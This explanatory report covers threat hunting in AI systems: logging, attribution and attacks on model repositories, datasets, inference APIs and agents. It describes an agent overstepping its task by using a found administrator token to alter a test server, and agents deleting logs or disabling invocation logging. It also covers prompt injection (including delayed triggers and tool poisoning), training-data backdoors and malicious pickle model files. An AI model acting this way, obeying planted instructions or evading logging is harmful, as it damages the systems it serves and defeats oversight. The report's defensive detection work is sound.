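# Threat Hunting in AI Systems: Baselines of Agent Behaviour and Anomalies in Model Repositories, Datasets and APIs

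## What is threat hunting, and what is hunted in an AI system?

Threat hunting is a deliberate search through an organisation's records for hostile or unauthorised activity that has not triggered an alert. Analysts start from the possibility that an intruder is already inside. They search telemetry, which records each action in a system, who or what performed it, when, and on what. In an AI system, telemetry covers model files, training data, the interfaces through which programs query a model, and the behaviour of agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps.

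Hunting complements alerting. An alerting rule is a condition that software checks against each new record, such as more than five failed logins on one account within a minute. In a column for SC Media, Jack Naglieri, chief executive of the security company Panther, explains that a team writing a rule asks one known question repeatedly ("did this pattern occur?"), while hunters ask open-ended questions. Nobody has yet turned these questions into rules, either because nobody thought of them or because the patterns would also match thousands of innocent events. Hunting and alerting can overlap. Naglieri counts it as hunting when a team checks its records for a newly published indicator of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, although the team could automate that check the next day.

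He also claims that insider abuse, slow misuse of credentials and supply-chain compromise usually come to light through hunts rather than alerts. He offers no figures for this, and his company sells security software, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's impression. It is easier to accept his remark that hunts occupy a team's most experienced people and that most organisations run formal hunts only a few times a year, if at all.

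Because teams can run so few hunts, they usually begin from an explicit hypothesis. In Help Net Security's *What vibe hunting gets right about AI threat hunting*, Aqsa Taylor of the security company Exaforce gives the example of an analyst who supposes that an intruder controlling somebody's account would create a new access key to keep access after the password changes. Amazon's cloud logs that action as CreateAccessKey, so the analyst searches for it. Colleagues can criticise the hypothesis, refine it and write it down. A simple rule that flagged every new key would raise many false alarms, because administrators often create keys for good reasons. Taylor suggests comparing the event with the identity's own history and with its peers to see whether this identity, in this role, normally creates keys.

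### Baselines, anomalies and the scoring of detectors

Such a comparison needs a baseline, a description of normal activity that a team either learns from past records or declares in advance. For example, a team might declare that the nightly build account never creates access keys. An anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline, such as that account creating a key. It may be harmless if, for instance, an engineer was replacing an old key. Security teams have long kept baselines for people, machines and accounts, a practice called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA).

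Three measures describe how well a detector separates hostile from harmless activity. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions in a month, and an attacker misuses 10 of them. A session is all the steps the agent takes on one task. A detector flags 8 of the 10 misused sessions and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of hostile cases that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
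- Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be hostile cases: 8 of 108, or about 7%.

The same detector can have an excellent false positive rate but poor precision, because hostile sessions are so rare. Recall can't be computed outside an experiment, because nobody knows how many hostile cases there were. A threat hunter looks for sessions like the two that the detector missed in this example.

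### The four assets

A model repository is a public or private store where people and programs upload, version and download model files. Write access is valuable to an intruder because every machine that loads an altered file becomes a target. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code during loading, and according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a model that carries malware may still work as its users expect. An intruder can also change the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, without touching the code. The GGUF format packages the weights with the template that assembles each prompt, so an intruder can leave both code and weights unchanged and add a few words to the template that put hidden instructions into every later request. With read access, an intruder can copy the model, use it without paying its owner, and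 rehearse attacks on it unobserved. In ordinary use, a few accounts, mostly automated build jobs, tend to write new versions around a release, and a much larger number of servers and researchers read them.

An intruder who adds, deletes or relabels samples in a training dataset can cause targeted errors in a model trained on it later, or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. MITRE points out that this behaviour can persist in the trained model after the poisoned data has gone, so a hunter who inspects only the current dataset may find nothing. The attack does not always require a break-in. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve new content from it. Intruders may also want to steal proprietary data because it is expensive to collect and annotate.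 A change to a dataset is weak evidence of an attack on its own, because collection jobs routinely append batches, annotators correct labels and engineers remove duplicates. It is also normal for a program to read the whole dataset at the start of a training run.

The inference API is the interface through which programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The simplest thing to steal through it is computing time, which the thief can use or resell while the victim is billed. MITRE describes commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models, some of it from victims' accounts, and spread their traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to spot. An attacker can also query the model repeatedly and train a working copy on its answers, or try to recover private information about the training data. The API can also serve as a hidden channel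 for sending commands to malware elsewhere on the network. MITRE cites SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2025, whose operators sent commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Legitimate traffic from an application usually goes to the same model, has prompts of similar length and follows a daily pattern, but its volume can jump when a customer launches a product or runs a large evaluation.

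Companies often give agents access to data and functions that ordinary users cannot access directly, and anyone who steers an agent can use its permissions. A tool call is a request that an agent makes to an outside function, such as reading a file or sending an email. An attacker can hide stolen information in the parameters of a tool call that looks routine, such as the body of a message, an edited document or an updated customer record.

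Normal behaviour is hardest to define for agents. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* explains that generative and agentic systems are probabilistic, so engineers cannot reason about a single path of execution as they would with conventional software. Two sessions that begin with the same request may use different tools in a different order. Any baseline has to allow for this variation, which an attacker can also use to avoid detection.

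### Three sources of hostile or unauthorised activity

A suspicious record may come from an outsider using stolen credentials, such as an API key found in a public code repository, a session cookie copied from a browser, or a token read from an agent's configuration file. MITRE observes that developers often leave credentials in such files for convenience, although safer stores exist.

The threat may instead be a legitimate agent misled by prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a support agent might open a ticket containing a sentence that tells it to look up another customer's details and include them in the reply. The attacker doesn't need to steal credentials or log in to anything. Some attackers also delay the effect. MITRE lists a technique in which the injected text tells the agent to wait for the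 user's next request before acting. This defeats safeguards that restrict an agent's tools only during the turn in which untrusted text is present. A hunter investigating the harmful tool call would see nothing odd immediately before it.

An agent can also exceed its assignment without an attacker prompting it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, and it finds an administrator's token on the machine and uses it to alter the server that runs the test. No one intended harm, but the action was unauthorised and had the same effects on the server as if an intruder had done it. The risk grows as agents become more independent, because there may be nobody watching when one exceeds its assignment. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as able to make decisions, take actions and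 complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

Valid credentials hide all of these, because an authentication check establishes only that a key is genuine, not who holds it or whether its owner would approve of the use. The outsider uses a real customer's key. The misled agent uses its own token to call a tool it has permission to call. The agent that exceeds its assignment uses its own token or another genuine one that it came across. None of these cases need produce a failed login or a refused request, the events that trigger many long-standing rules. MITRE's entry on credential theft notes that legitimate credentials can make human intruders "harder to detect".

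AI systems make this worse because much of their activity comes from programs using non-human identities, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to authenticate itself. Programs can run at any hour, and an analyst cannot check with them, as with an employee, whether a 40-gigabyte download on a Saturday night was intended. If several agents share one service account, the log may not even show which one acted. The hunter has to rely on context: where the request came from, what that identity usually does, and what the agent had read before it acted.

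Telling the sources apart matters because their remedies differ. Replacing a stolen key locks out the outsider, but it doesn't remove a planted document, which the agent will read again with its new key. An agent that overreached on its own needs narrower permissions, and searching for an attacker would waste time.

### MITRE ATLAS

Hunters need ideas about what an attacker might do, and for AI systems they usually look in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS and also maintains ATT&CK, the older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Both catalogues are organised into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. A tactic is something the attacker is trying to achieve, such as initial access or exfiltration; a technique is a way of achieving it; a sub-technique is a more specific variant. Cunningham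 and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase contributed to the recent expansion of ATLAS, and that MITRE now updates it monthly.

The July 2026 data file contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for the September 2025 version. The extra tactic is lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one system to another. In that entry, MITRE calls agents valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

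Agents account for much of the growth. At the end of September 2025, MITRE added techniques for planting instructions in an agent's memory, altering its configuration and exfiltrating data through its tool calls. In November 2025 it added four more: harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, poisoning the data those tools retrieve, tricking agents that browse the web into clicking or copying something harmful, and using an agent's tools to destroy data. In January 2026 it added another two. In one, the attacker launches their own agent inside the victim's environment. In the other, the attacker uses an agent already there to relay commands, perhaps instructing it not to tell the user.

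Tool poisoning followed in March 2026, and in July MITRE split it into three sub-techniques that a hunter would have to look for in different places. An attacker can poison a tool's definition, the description that the model reads when it decides how to use the tool. This can affect an agent that never calls the poisoned tool, because the description sits in the model's context and can change how the agent uses trusted tools. An attacker can also poison the implementation. For example, an email tool might send the requested message but secretly add a blind-copy recipient, in which case the model follows no malicious instruction. Finally, the tool can return a poisoned response that mixes instructions with genuine results.

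MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it, from "Feasible" (shown to work in a research setting) up to "Realized" (used in actual attacks). It grades poisoned implementations as Realized and poisoned responses as Feasible. These grades can help a team decide what to hunt for first.

MITRE describes attack techniques from the attacker's side, including his purpose and the steps he takes on his own machines, but the victim's logs record only what happened on the victim's systems. A hunter therefore cannot use the catalogue directly as a list of things to search for. In "Extract AI Model", for example, the attacker queries a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. The API's owner sees the queries but not the training, and a customer running a large evaluation may send much the same queries. Some techniques leave no record with the victim because the attacker prepares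 them offline on his own copy of a model. MITRE also defines its techniques as the acts of an adversary, so an agent that exceeds its assignment unprompted does not fit naturally among them, even where its tool calls would look identical in the log to those made in an attack.

The gap between describing a technique and searching for it is visible in ATT&CK, which has had longer to mature. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems in the October release, along with 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which are more specific pieces of search logic. There are about two and a half analytics per strategy, and they draw on 106 kinds of data. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 analytics for Windows security logs and concluded that a mapping to ATT&CK alone does not show how deep or how good the detection is. A team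 can have an analytic mapped to a technique and still miss most of the ways of carrying it out.

To turn a technique into a search, the hunter needs to know which of the organisation's logs would hold the trace and what that log looks like on an ordinary day. For example, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" might become a query for sessions in the past 30 days in which the invoicing agent opened a document from outside the company and then sent mail to a domain it had never written to before. The table pairs each asset with one technique from MITRE's July 2026 file. The traces are inferences from how each attack works, and harmless activity can produce every one of them.

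| Asset | ATLAS technique | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | A changed file under an existing model name, with no build job to account for it |
| Training dataset | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Samples or labels that changed outside any scheduled import or correction |
| Inference API | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | A long run of unusually varied queries from one account, or from several accounts that behave alike |
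| Agent with tools | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | A tool call that carries internal data to a recipient new to that agent |

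## Which records must exist before a hunt can begin?

Most traces of an attack survive only if somebody turned on the right logs beforehand. If nobody recorded which documents an invoicing agent opened last month, a hunter can't find out today. The records come from several layers of an AI system, and each layer's logs omit details that another layer's may contain.

### Repositories and datasets

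The audit log of a model repository typically lists which account uploaded, downloaded or deleted a file, and when. A hunter can use it to find a new version that no build job produced, but not to tell whether the new weights behave differently from the old ones or where a downloaded copy went next.

A dataset's version history stores its successive states, so a hunter can compare two versions and list every sample that changed. It doesn't record who reads the data, so it doesn't help with theft. It also misses tampering if an intruder alters a file, waits for a training run to read it and restores the original before anyone saves the next version. In Git, a widely used version-control program, the author's name on a change comes from settings on the author's own computer, so anyone can enter a colleague's name. The server's record of the account that uploaded the change is better evidence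 of who made it.

Many companies keep models and datasets in ordinary cloud storage. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, does not record reads and writes of individual stored objects by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. AWS classes these as data events, which are often high in volume and cost extra to log. If a company keeps its model weights in Amazon's S3 storage and has never changed this setting, CloudTrail will have no record of an intruder downloading them.

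### Cloud audit logs and inference API logs

A cloud audit log records requests to the provider's services, including requests to run a model. AWS gives an example entry for a model call on Bedrock, its service for running models from many developers. The entry contains the user's name, the access key's ID, the time, the IP address, the software that sent the request and the model. It doesn't contain the prompt or the output. A hunter could use such entries to find a key being used from a new IP address, but not to learn whether the caller asked for a translation or for help breaking into a network.

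To see what was sent to a model and what it returned, the hunter needs Bedrock's model invocation logging, which stores full requests and responses. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this logging is off by default. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a team that enables it only where its own applications run would have no record of what a thief sent or received through the same account in another region. The logging also covers only one of Bedrock's two endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. AWS records calls through the other endpoint, bedrock-mantle, in CloudTrail, so the hunter could see that they took place but not what they contained.

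| Record on AWS | On by default? | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail events for ordinary model calls | Yes | Caller, key identifier, time, IP address and model |
| CloudTrail events for calls to Bedrock agents and searches of knowledge bases | No | The identity behind each call, and its time |
| CloudTrail events for AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools | No | Information about requests through the gateway |
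| CloudTrail events for reads and writes of S3 objects | No | The identity that read or wrote each object, and the time |
| Bedrock model invocation logging | No | Full prompts and outputs, token counts and caller |

By default, CloudTrail records an application's direct calls to a model but not its calls to a Bedrock agent. Cost is one reason a team might leave the agent records off, since AWS charges extra for them and warns that a busy gateway can produce thousands of log entries in a short time. Teams on Azure or Google Cloud need to check which records their provider leaves off by default and whether the others include prompts and outputs.

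Even when logging is on, a hunter can miscount calls. When a program requests a streamed response from Bedrock, CloudTrail records one event for the request and a second, nearly identical event with the token counts when the stream ends. A hunter who counted both would see an application's calls appear to double when its developers switched to streaming. AWS advises counting only events of the type AwsApiCall.

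### Agent traces

An inference log records each model call separately. To see that an agent read an email, then searched a customer database, then sent a message, a hunter needs a trace, which records a session's model calls and tool calls in order. The software that runs the agent has to produce the trace.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in such records so that a team can search the output of different programs together. Each operation becomes a span, a record with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Related spans share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields for generative AI, including gen_ai.agent.id for the agent, gen_ai.conversation.id for the session, gen_ai.tool.name for the tool, and others for the tool's arguments and result.

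A program can follow these conventions and still record very little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields on every model call, the operation name and the provider name. Prompts, outputs and system instructions are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain personal data. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the agent's identifier only where one applies, and the conversation's identifier only where one is available.

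The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.39 added fields for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release.

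Field names change between versions, which can mislead a hunter. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, but OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing software to keep emitting the old version by default. A company may therefore hold records under both names. A search on the new name misses agents that still use the old one, and the hunter could take the lack of results to mean that nothing is wrong. Teams can prevent this by renaming fields as records arrive. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, describes this method for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which already sets many of the fields itself.

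What a trace contains also depends on where the team collects it. Some companies route model traffic through a gateway, a server between their applications and the models. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, concedes that gateways miss planning, retrieval and tool use inside the application, as well as any call that bypasses them. Developers have to add logging to the agent's own software to record those internal steps.

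### Process and network records

Host records show which programs started on the machine or container where the agent runs, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. Suppose an agent's trace shows one tool call, which ran a script named build.py without error. The host records might show that the script started a second program, which read a credentials file and connected to an unfamiliar server. The trace would omit this because the agent's software recorded only the command and its result.

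Host records have the opposite weakness, because they can show that the script ran but not that the agent ran it because of an instruction on a web page. Network records usually give an address and a volume of data, but encryption hides the content, and the records tend to identify a process or an IP address rather than a user or an agent. Security Boulevard (2026) recommends linking network, container and secret-access logs to identity logs, because an attacker who controls the machine could otherwise use its tokens without any clear link to an identity. The reasoning is sound, though the advice is general and has no measurements behind it.

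The operating system produces these records independently of the agent's software, so a hunter can compare them with the agent's trace. If a process started inside the agent's container and no tool call explains it, either the trace is incomplete or something other than the agent started the process.

### One tool call as a record

The following invented record describes one tool call by an invoicing agent. The credential field holds the account name and not the secret, because anyone who can read the log could use the secret.

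| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-09-14 10:42:07 UTC |
| User | m.osei, accounts clerk |
| Agent | invoice-agent-03 |
| Session | s-7f21 |
| Step | 6 |
| Tool | send_email |
| Arguments | To: billing@northgate.example; attachment: ledger-q3.csv |
| Data touched | ledger-q3.csv, classed as customer records |
| Credential used | svc-finance, a service account |
| Outcome | Sent |

The team can use the session and step to find what the agent read before it sent the email. The credential field identifies which key to replace if the email was hostile, and the user field identifies someone the team can ask about it.

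Now suppose that three agents share the svc-finance account and the company's logs have no agent field. The hunter can still see that an email with customer records went to Northgate during Osei's session. But one of the three agents chases late payments and sends ledgers to new addresses every day, while the invoicing agent has never done so. Without the agent's identifier, the hunter can't judge whether the email is suspicious, because that depends on what is normal for the agent that sent it, and the team doesn't know which agent to stop.

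Common lists of fields also leave the user and the credential out of this record. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends recording the time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, reason for the decision and outcome, but lists neither. OpenTelemetry's generative AI fields omit them too. An engineer can often work out why an agent failed without them, but a hunter needs both, so a security team will usually have to add them.

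### Why attribution fails

An agent that uses a person's credentials is hard to tell apart from that person. If a developer's coding agent uses her cloud token, the cloud provider's log records her identity whether she typed a command or the agent chose it. Giving each agent its own identity separates these cases, as long as the records also name the user for whom it acted. Bedrock's invocation log automatically includes the role or user behind each call, so two agents that share a role and a session name look the same. Developers can attach tags, such as an agent's name, but the calling program supplies them, so an intruder who controls that program can write any tags they like.

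When agents create other agents, there are more steps between a person's request and the resulting action. Suppose a research agent creates a second agent, which creates a third that deletes a database table. The database's log may name only the third agent, which no person started. To find the original request, the hunter needs either the parent's identifier in each record or a trace identifier that every service passes on. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* recommends passing the trace identifier across every service boundary, including handoffs between agents. If one service drops it, the trace splits in two, and the deletion appears to have no original request.

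Some agents exist for only the few seconds that a task takes. By the time a hunter investigates, the agent's container and any logs stored inside it may be gone, and another container may have its network address. The agent also runs too briefly to have its own baseline, for which AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data, so the hunter has to compare it with earlier agents of the same kind. Each record therefore needs an identifier unique to that agent and another, such as a name and version, that it shares with every agent built from the same template.

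### The AEBA draft

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for records of agent behaviour, as a counterpart to UEBA. Each event would carry identifiers for the agent and the machine it runs on, the time, a sequence number, a type and details of the action. The mandatory fields do not include the human user. A digital signature would let the recipient check which key signed the event and whether anyone had changed it since. When an agent created another, the parent would have to sign a record of it, and the child's permissions could not exceed the parent's. The proposal also requires signed records of changes to an agent's code, dependencies or model, so that an analyst can see whether a sudden change in behaviour followed an update.

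AEBA is one person's proposal, not a standard. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists the April version as an individual draft with no intended status as an RFC, the series in which the IETF publishes its standards. The August version, which expires on 27 February 2027, still omits the exact format of the baseline records that organisations would exchange, and it supports its claims with a worked example rather than tests.

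Its most useful idea for a hunter is a way to notice deleted records. Each event includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the previous event. If an intruder deletes event 14,823, the sequence numbers skip from 14,822 to 14,824, and the hash in event 14,824 matches no remaining event. But if the intruder blocks every later event, the log has no gap and the agent just seems inactive. An intruder who controls the signing key can also produce false events with valid signatures.

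### Recording content without exposing people

Prompts and tool arguments are often the best evidence of what an attacker did, because an injected instruction or a stolen record appears there in full. They also contain customers' names, medical details and passwords. A store of every prompt is itself worth stealing, and it lets security staff read conversations that users thought were private. Several measures reduce this conflict, though each has a drawback for the hunter.

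A team can replace sensitive values with hashes. The same email address always gives the same hash, so a hunter can see that an agent wrote to a new recipient without learning who it was. Sharif recommends this when the analyst only needs to match records. Ordinary hashes of guessable values offer weak protection because anyone can hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Two addresses at the same company have unrelated hashes, so a team that wants to search by domain has to hash the domain separately.

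Redaction removes personal data altogether. AWS advises redacting logs before they are stored, because afterwards everyone who reads them creates a data protection concern. An instruction planted in a document may survive redaction, because it may contain no personal data. But in the invoicing example, the recipient's address is both personal data and the main evidence, and redacting it would make the email look routine.

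The team could instead keep full content in a separate store that only a few investigators can open, while most analysts work with tool names, times and identifiers. Sharif would also require an audit record of access to the data. The separate store preserves the evidence, but those investigators can still misuse it, and a breach would expose all of it.

Keeping logs for a short time limits how much a breach can expose, but hunting requires older records. AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days, debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. A search of the past 30 days that uses the four weeks before them as a baseline needs 58 days of records. A team that files its agent traces as debugging logs won't have enough records for even a two-week baseline and a period to compare with it. One compromise is to delete prompts and outputs early and keep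 the other fields for 90 days. A hunter who discovers an intrusion 60 days after it happened can then see which tools the agent called, but not what it had read.

### Keeping logs beyond the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to delete the logs there. If told to free disk space, for example, it might delete them as clutter, with no intent to hide anything. An agent or intruder with broad cloud permissions can also turn off model invocation logging or redirect it to storage an attacker controls. Redirecting it sends new prompts and outputs to the attacker, and the company's own log stops recording them. *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, from detection.fyi, recommends letting only a few administrative roles change these settings, alerting on any change, and treating data sent to an attacker's storage as exposed.

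The agent's identity should have no permission to alter or delete records once they leave its machine. For important logs, AWS recommends S3 Object Lock in Compliance mode, which prevents changes to stored records for a set period. AWS delivers Bedrock's invocation logs only to storage in the same account and region as the model calls, so a team that wants them to survive a compromise of that account has to copy them to another account.

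Permanent storage makes privacy harder to protect. If redaction misses a password and it ends up in a locked log, the team can't remove it until the lock expires and has to change the password instead. A customer's request for erasure raises the same problem. Sharif accepts that erasing data from a chain of hashed events may partly destroy the proof that nobody tampered with the chain. A team can avoid some of these problems by locking the identifiers and times for a long period and storing the content separately under a shorter lock.

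## Which signs show tampering with, or theft from, a model repository?

Hidden code in a model file is easier to detect than altered weights because it has to start a program, read a file or contact a server, which host records can show. Altered weights do nothing unusual on the machine, so a hunter has to find the alteration in the repository's records. Theft changes nothing in the repository, so the evidence is who downloaded which files and where the data went next.

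### How loading a model can run code

Saving a trained model to a file is called serialisation. The safetensors format stores the weights as numbers with a short description of their layout, and contains no executable code. Python's pickle format instead stores instructions for rebuilding the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these instructions can import a function and call it with arguments chosen by the file's author. A harmless file might use this to rebuild an array, but a hostile one can import os.system, which runs shell commands, and use it to download and start a program. The command runs with the permissions of the process that loads the model.

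A file's name isn't enough to tell whether it contains a pickle. PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, normally packs a pickle inside a ZIP archive with an extension such as .pt or .bin.

Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so a damaged file can still do harm before it fails to load. ReversingLabs, a software security company, made a pickle that wrote a text file to disk, then inserted one invalid byte just before the pickle's end. Loading it produced an error, but the text file was already on the disk. A hunter who finds a failed model load in the logs should consider that the file may have run code before the error.

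Moving to safetensors removes this risk from the weights file, but it doesn't show that the weights are the ones the publisher trained, and the same repository may also contain Python scripts. Many publishers still use pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular of these models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. A team that treated every pickle file as an attack would mostly investigate ordinary models.

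### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Several companies and researchers scan uploads to Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports about 100 models with harmful payloads. JFrog, which sells software supply-chain tools, adds that most uploads that look malicious are experiments by researchers or bug-bounty hunters, such as one that only opens the calculator.

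It can be hard to tell an experiment from an attack. A user called baller423 uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets someone else run commands on it. The shell connected to an address belonging to a South Korean research network. JFrog let it connect from an isolated machine stocked with fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection dropped a day later. A similar model, with the same payload but a different address, carried a warning on its page not to download it. JFrog suspects that researchers were behind both models. A company whose server had loaded either one would still have to treat the server as compromised, because it couldn't know who was at the other end.

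*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports scans with ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in a controlled environment and records what it asks the operating system to do. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, the tool found 41 malicious ones, or about 1 in 2,600. The paper describes only two of the 41 as real-world malware. A scan of 40,000 models on two other platforms, ModelScope and Kaggle, found no malicious models. These are minimum figures, because the tool detects only payloads that act during the test.

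One of the two real cases was a repository called lqc_model. Its page described a language model that should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was 10.2 kB and held little except a command to open a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of the platform's scanners had detected it. Comparing the file's size with the size expected for the described model would have exposed the problem without loading the file.

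Hunters can use such research as a source of names and hashes to look for. ReversingLabs published the hashes of four malicious files from two repositories, and a team can search its download logs and caches for them. Hugging Face removed those repositories within 24 hours of the report, but the removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### How often scanners are wrong

Most scanners are static, meaning they look for potentially dangerous functions in a file without loading it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan. The method's weakness is that harmless models use some of the same functions. For example, many object-detection models call getattr while loading. This function fetches a named part of an object, and an attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands.

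The table gives results from two tests. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files and calculated each scanner's rates only from the files it could read. Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious files.

| Scanner | False positive rate, Qin and colleagues | Recall, Qin and colleagues | False positive rate, Ali and Case | Recall, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 100% | 6.3% | 94.0% |
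| ModelScan | 4.9% | 91.6% | 6.3% | 89.3% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 2.4% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 36.1% | 97.6% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 56.0% |

The tests share many files but give very different recall figures for Fickling. Ali and Case report that it couldn't parse PyTorch archives, whereas Qin and colleagues got a result from it on 98.9% of files. Presumably the versions or settings differed. A team can learn more about how a scanner will behave by running it on its own models than by relying on a published rate. ModelScan's figures also overstate its performance, because it failed to read a fifth of the files in the larger test.

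DITTO and ModelShield have the lowest false positive rates, but each tool's developers ran its tests. DITTO works through the pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the way the file uses each function makes sense for rebuilding a model. Its accuracy depends on that language model: when Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. ModelShield's low recall is partly due to how "malicious" was defined. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. Another nine needed Windows or missing software.

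On a public platform, false alarms far outnumber real finds. Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. The scanners flagged 565 files, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of them as malicious. That is a false positive rate of about 5.6% and a precision of 1.4%, so an analyst would have opened about 70 flagged files for each malicious one.

Hugging Face's own labels also include false alarms. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied, 21 were labelled "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. A further 2,998, about a third of those with a scan result, were labelled "caution". False alarms occur partly because the site shows the most severe label from any of its scanners, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports, so one scanner's mistake is enough. JFrog's scanner, for example, labelled harmless models "Unsafe" because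 they contained Lambda layers, which let the Keras framework run code supplied with a model.

Attackers can also evade static scanners by changing how a malicious file is packaged. The two models that ReversingLabs found were compressed with 7z instead of ZIP, which is probably why PickleScan didn't flag them. Ali and Case tried ten ways of packaging or loading a malicious file, and the best static scanner caught five. ModelShield caught all ten, because the payload does the same thing once it runs. A clean static scan is therefore weak evidence that a file from an unknown publisher is safe.

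### Ranking the signs of tampering

The signs below are ordered from those that seldom have a harmless cause to those that usually do. The order is a judgement, since nobody has published rates of harmless causes for most of them.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loading or first using a model starts a shell | A researcher's test file, or a library that calls a helper program | Host and network records of every machine that loaded it |
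| Someone else registers a deleted account name | A stranger wanted the name | Whether any code still fetches models under it |
| A signature or hash doesn't match | A damaged download, or a conversion that nobody signed again | A fresh copy from the publisher |
| New weights appear without a release record | An engineer uploaded a fix by hand | The build jobs, and the account's owner |
| Loading opens a network connection | The library fetched a missing file | The destination, and what the process read beforehand |
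| The file format changes | Routine conversion | Whether the new format can run code |
| A new account commits a change | A new employee or build job | What the account changed |

The best evidence is for signs that appear when a model is loaded. None of the 252 harmless models in Ali and Case's test triggered any of ModelShield's patterns, though with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.2%. Each pattern is a sequence of events. The reverse-shell pattern, for example, requires a process to open a connection to an outside host, redirect its input and output to that connection, and start a shell. Single events are much less informative. Ali and Case report that an earlier tool, by Casey and colleagues, looked for individual operations such as opening a connection, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

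A hunter can search host records in the same way, for Python processes that read a model file and started sh, bash or PowerShell soon afterwards. The search should also cover the model's first use, because in 19 of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, the payload ran only when ModelShield used the model after loading it. The port number helps little, because one of the payloads sent stolen data over ordinary encrypted web traffic on port 443.

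### Reused account names

On Hugging Face, programs fetch a model by its author's name and its own name, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. If the author deletes the account, the account name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The researchers, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models that Google's Vertex AI still offered although the author's account no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under the original model's name. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container that ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

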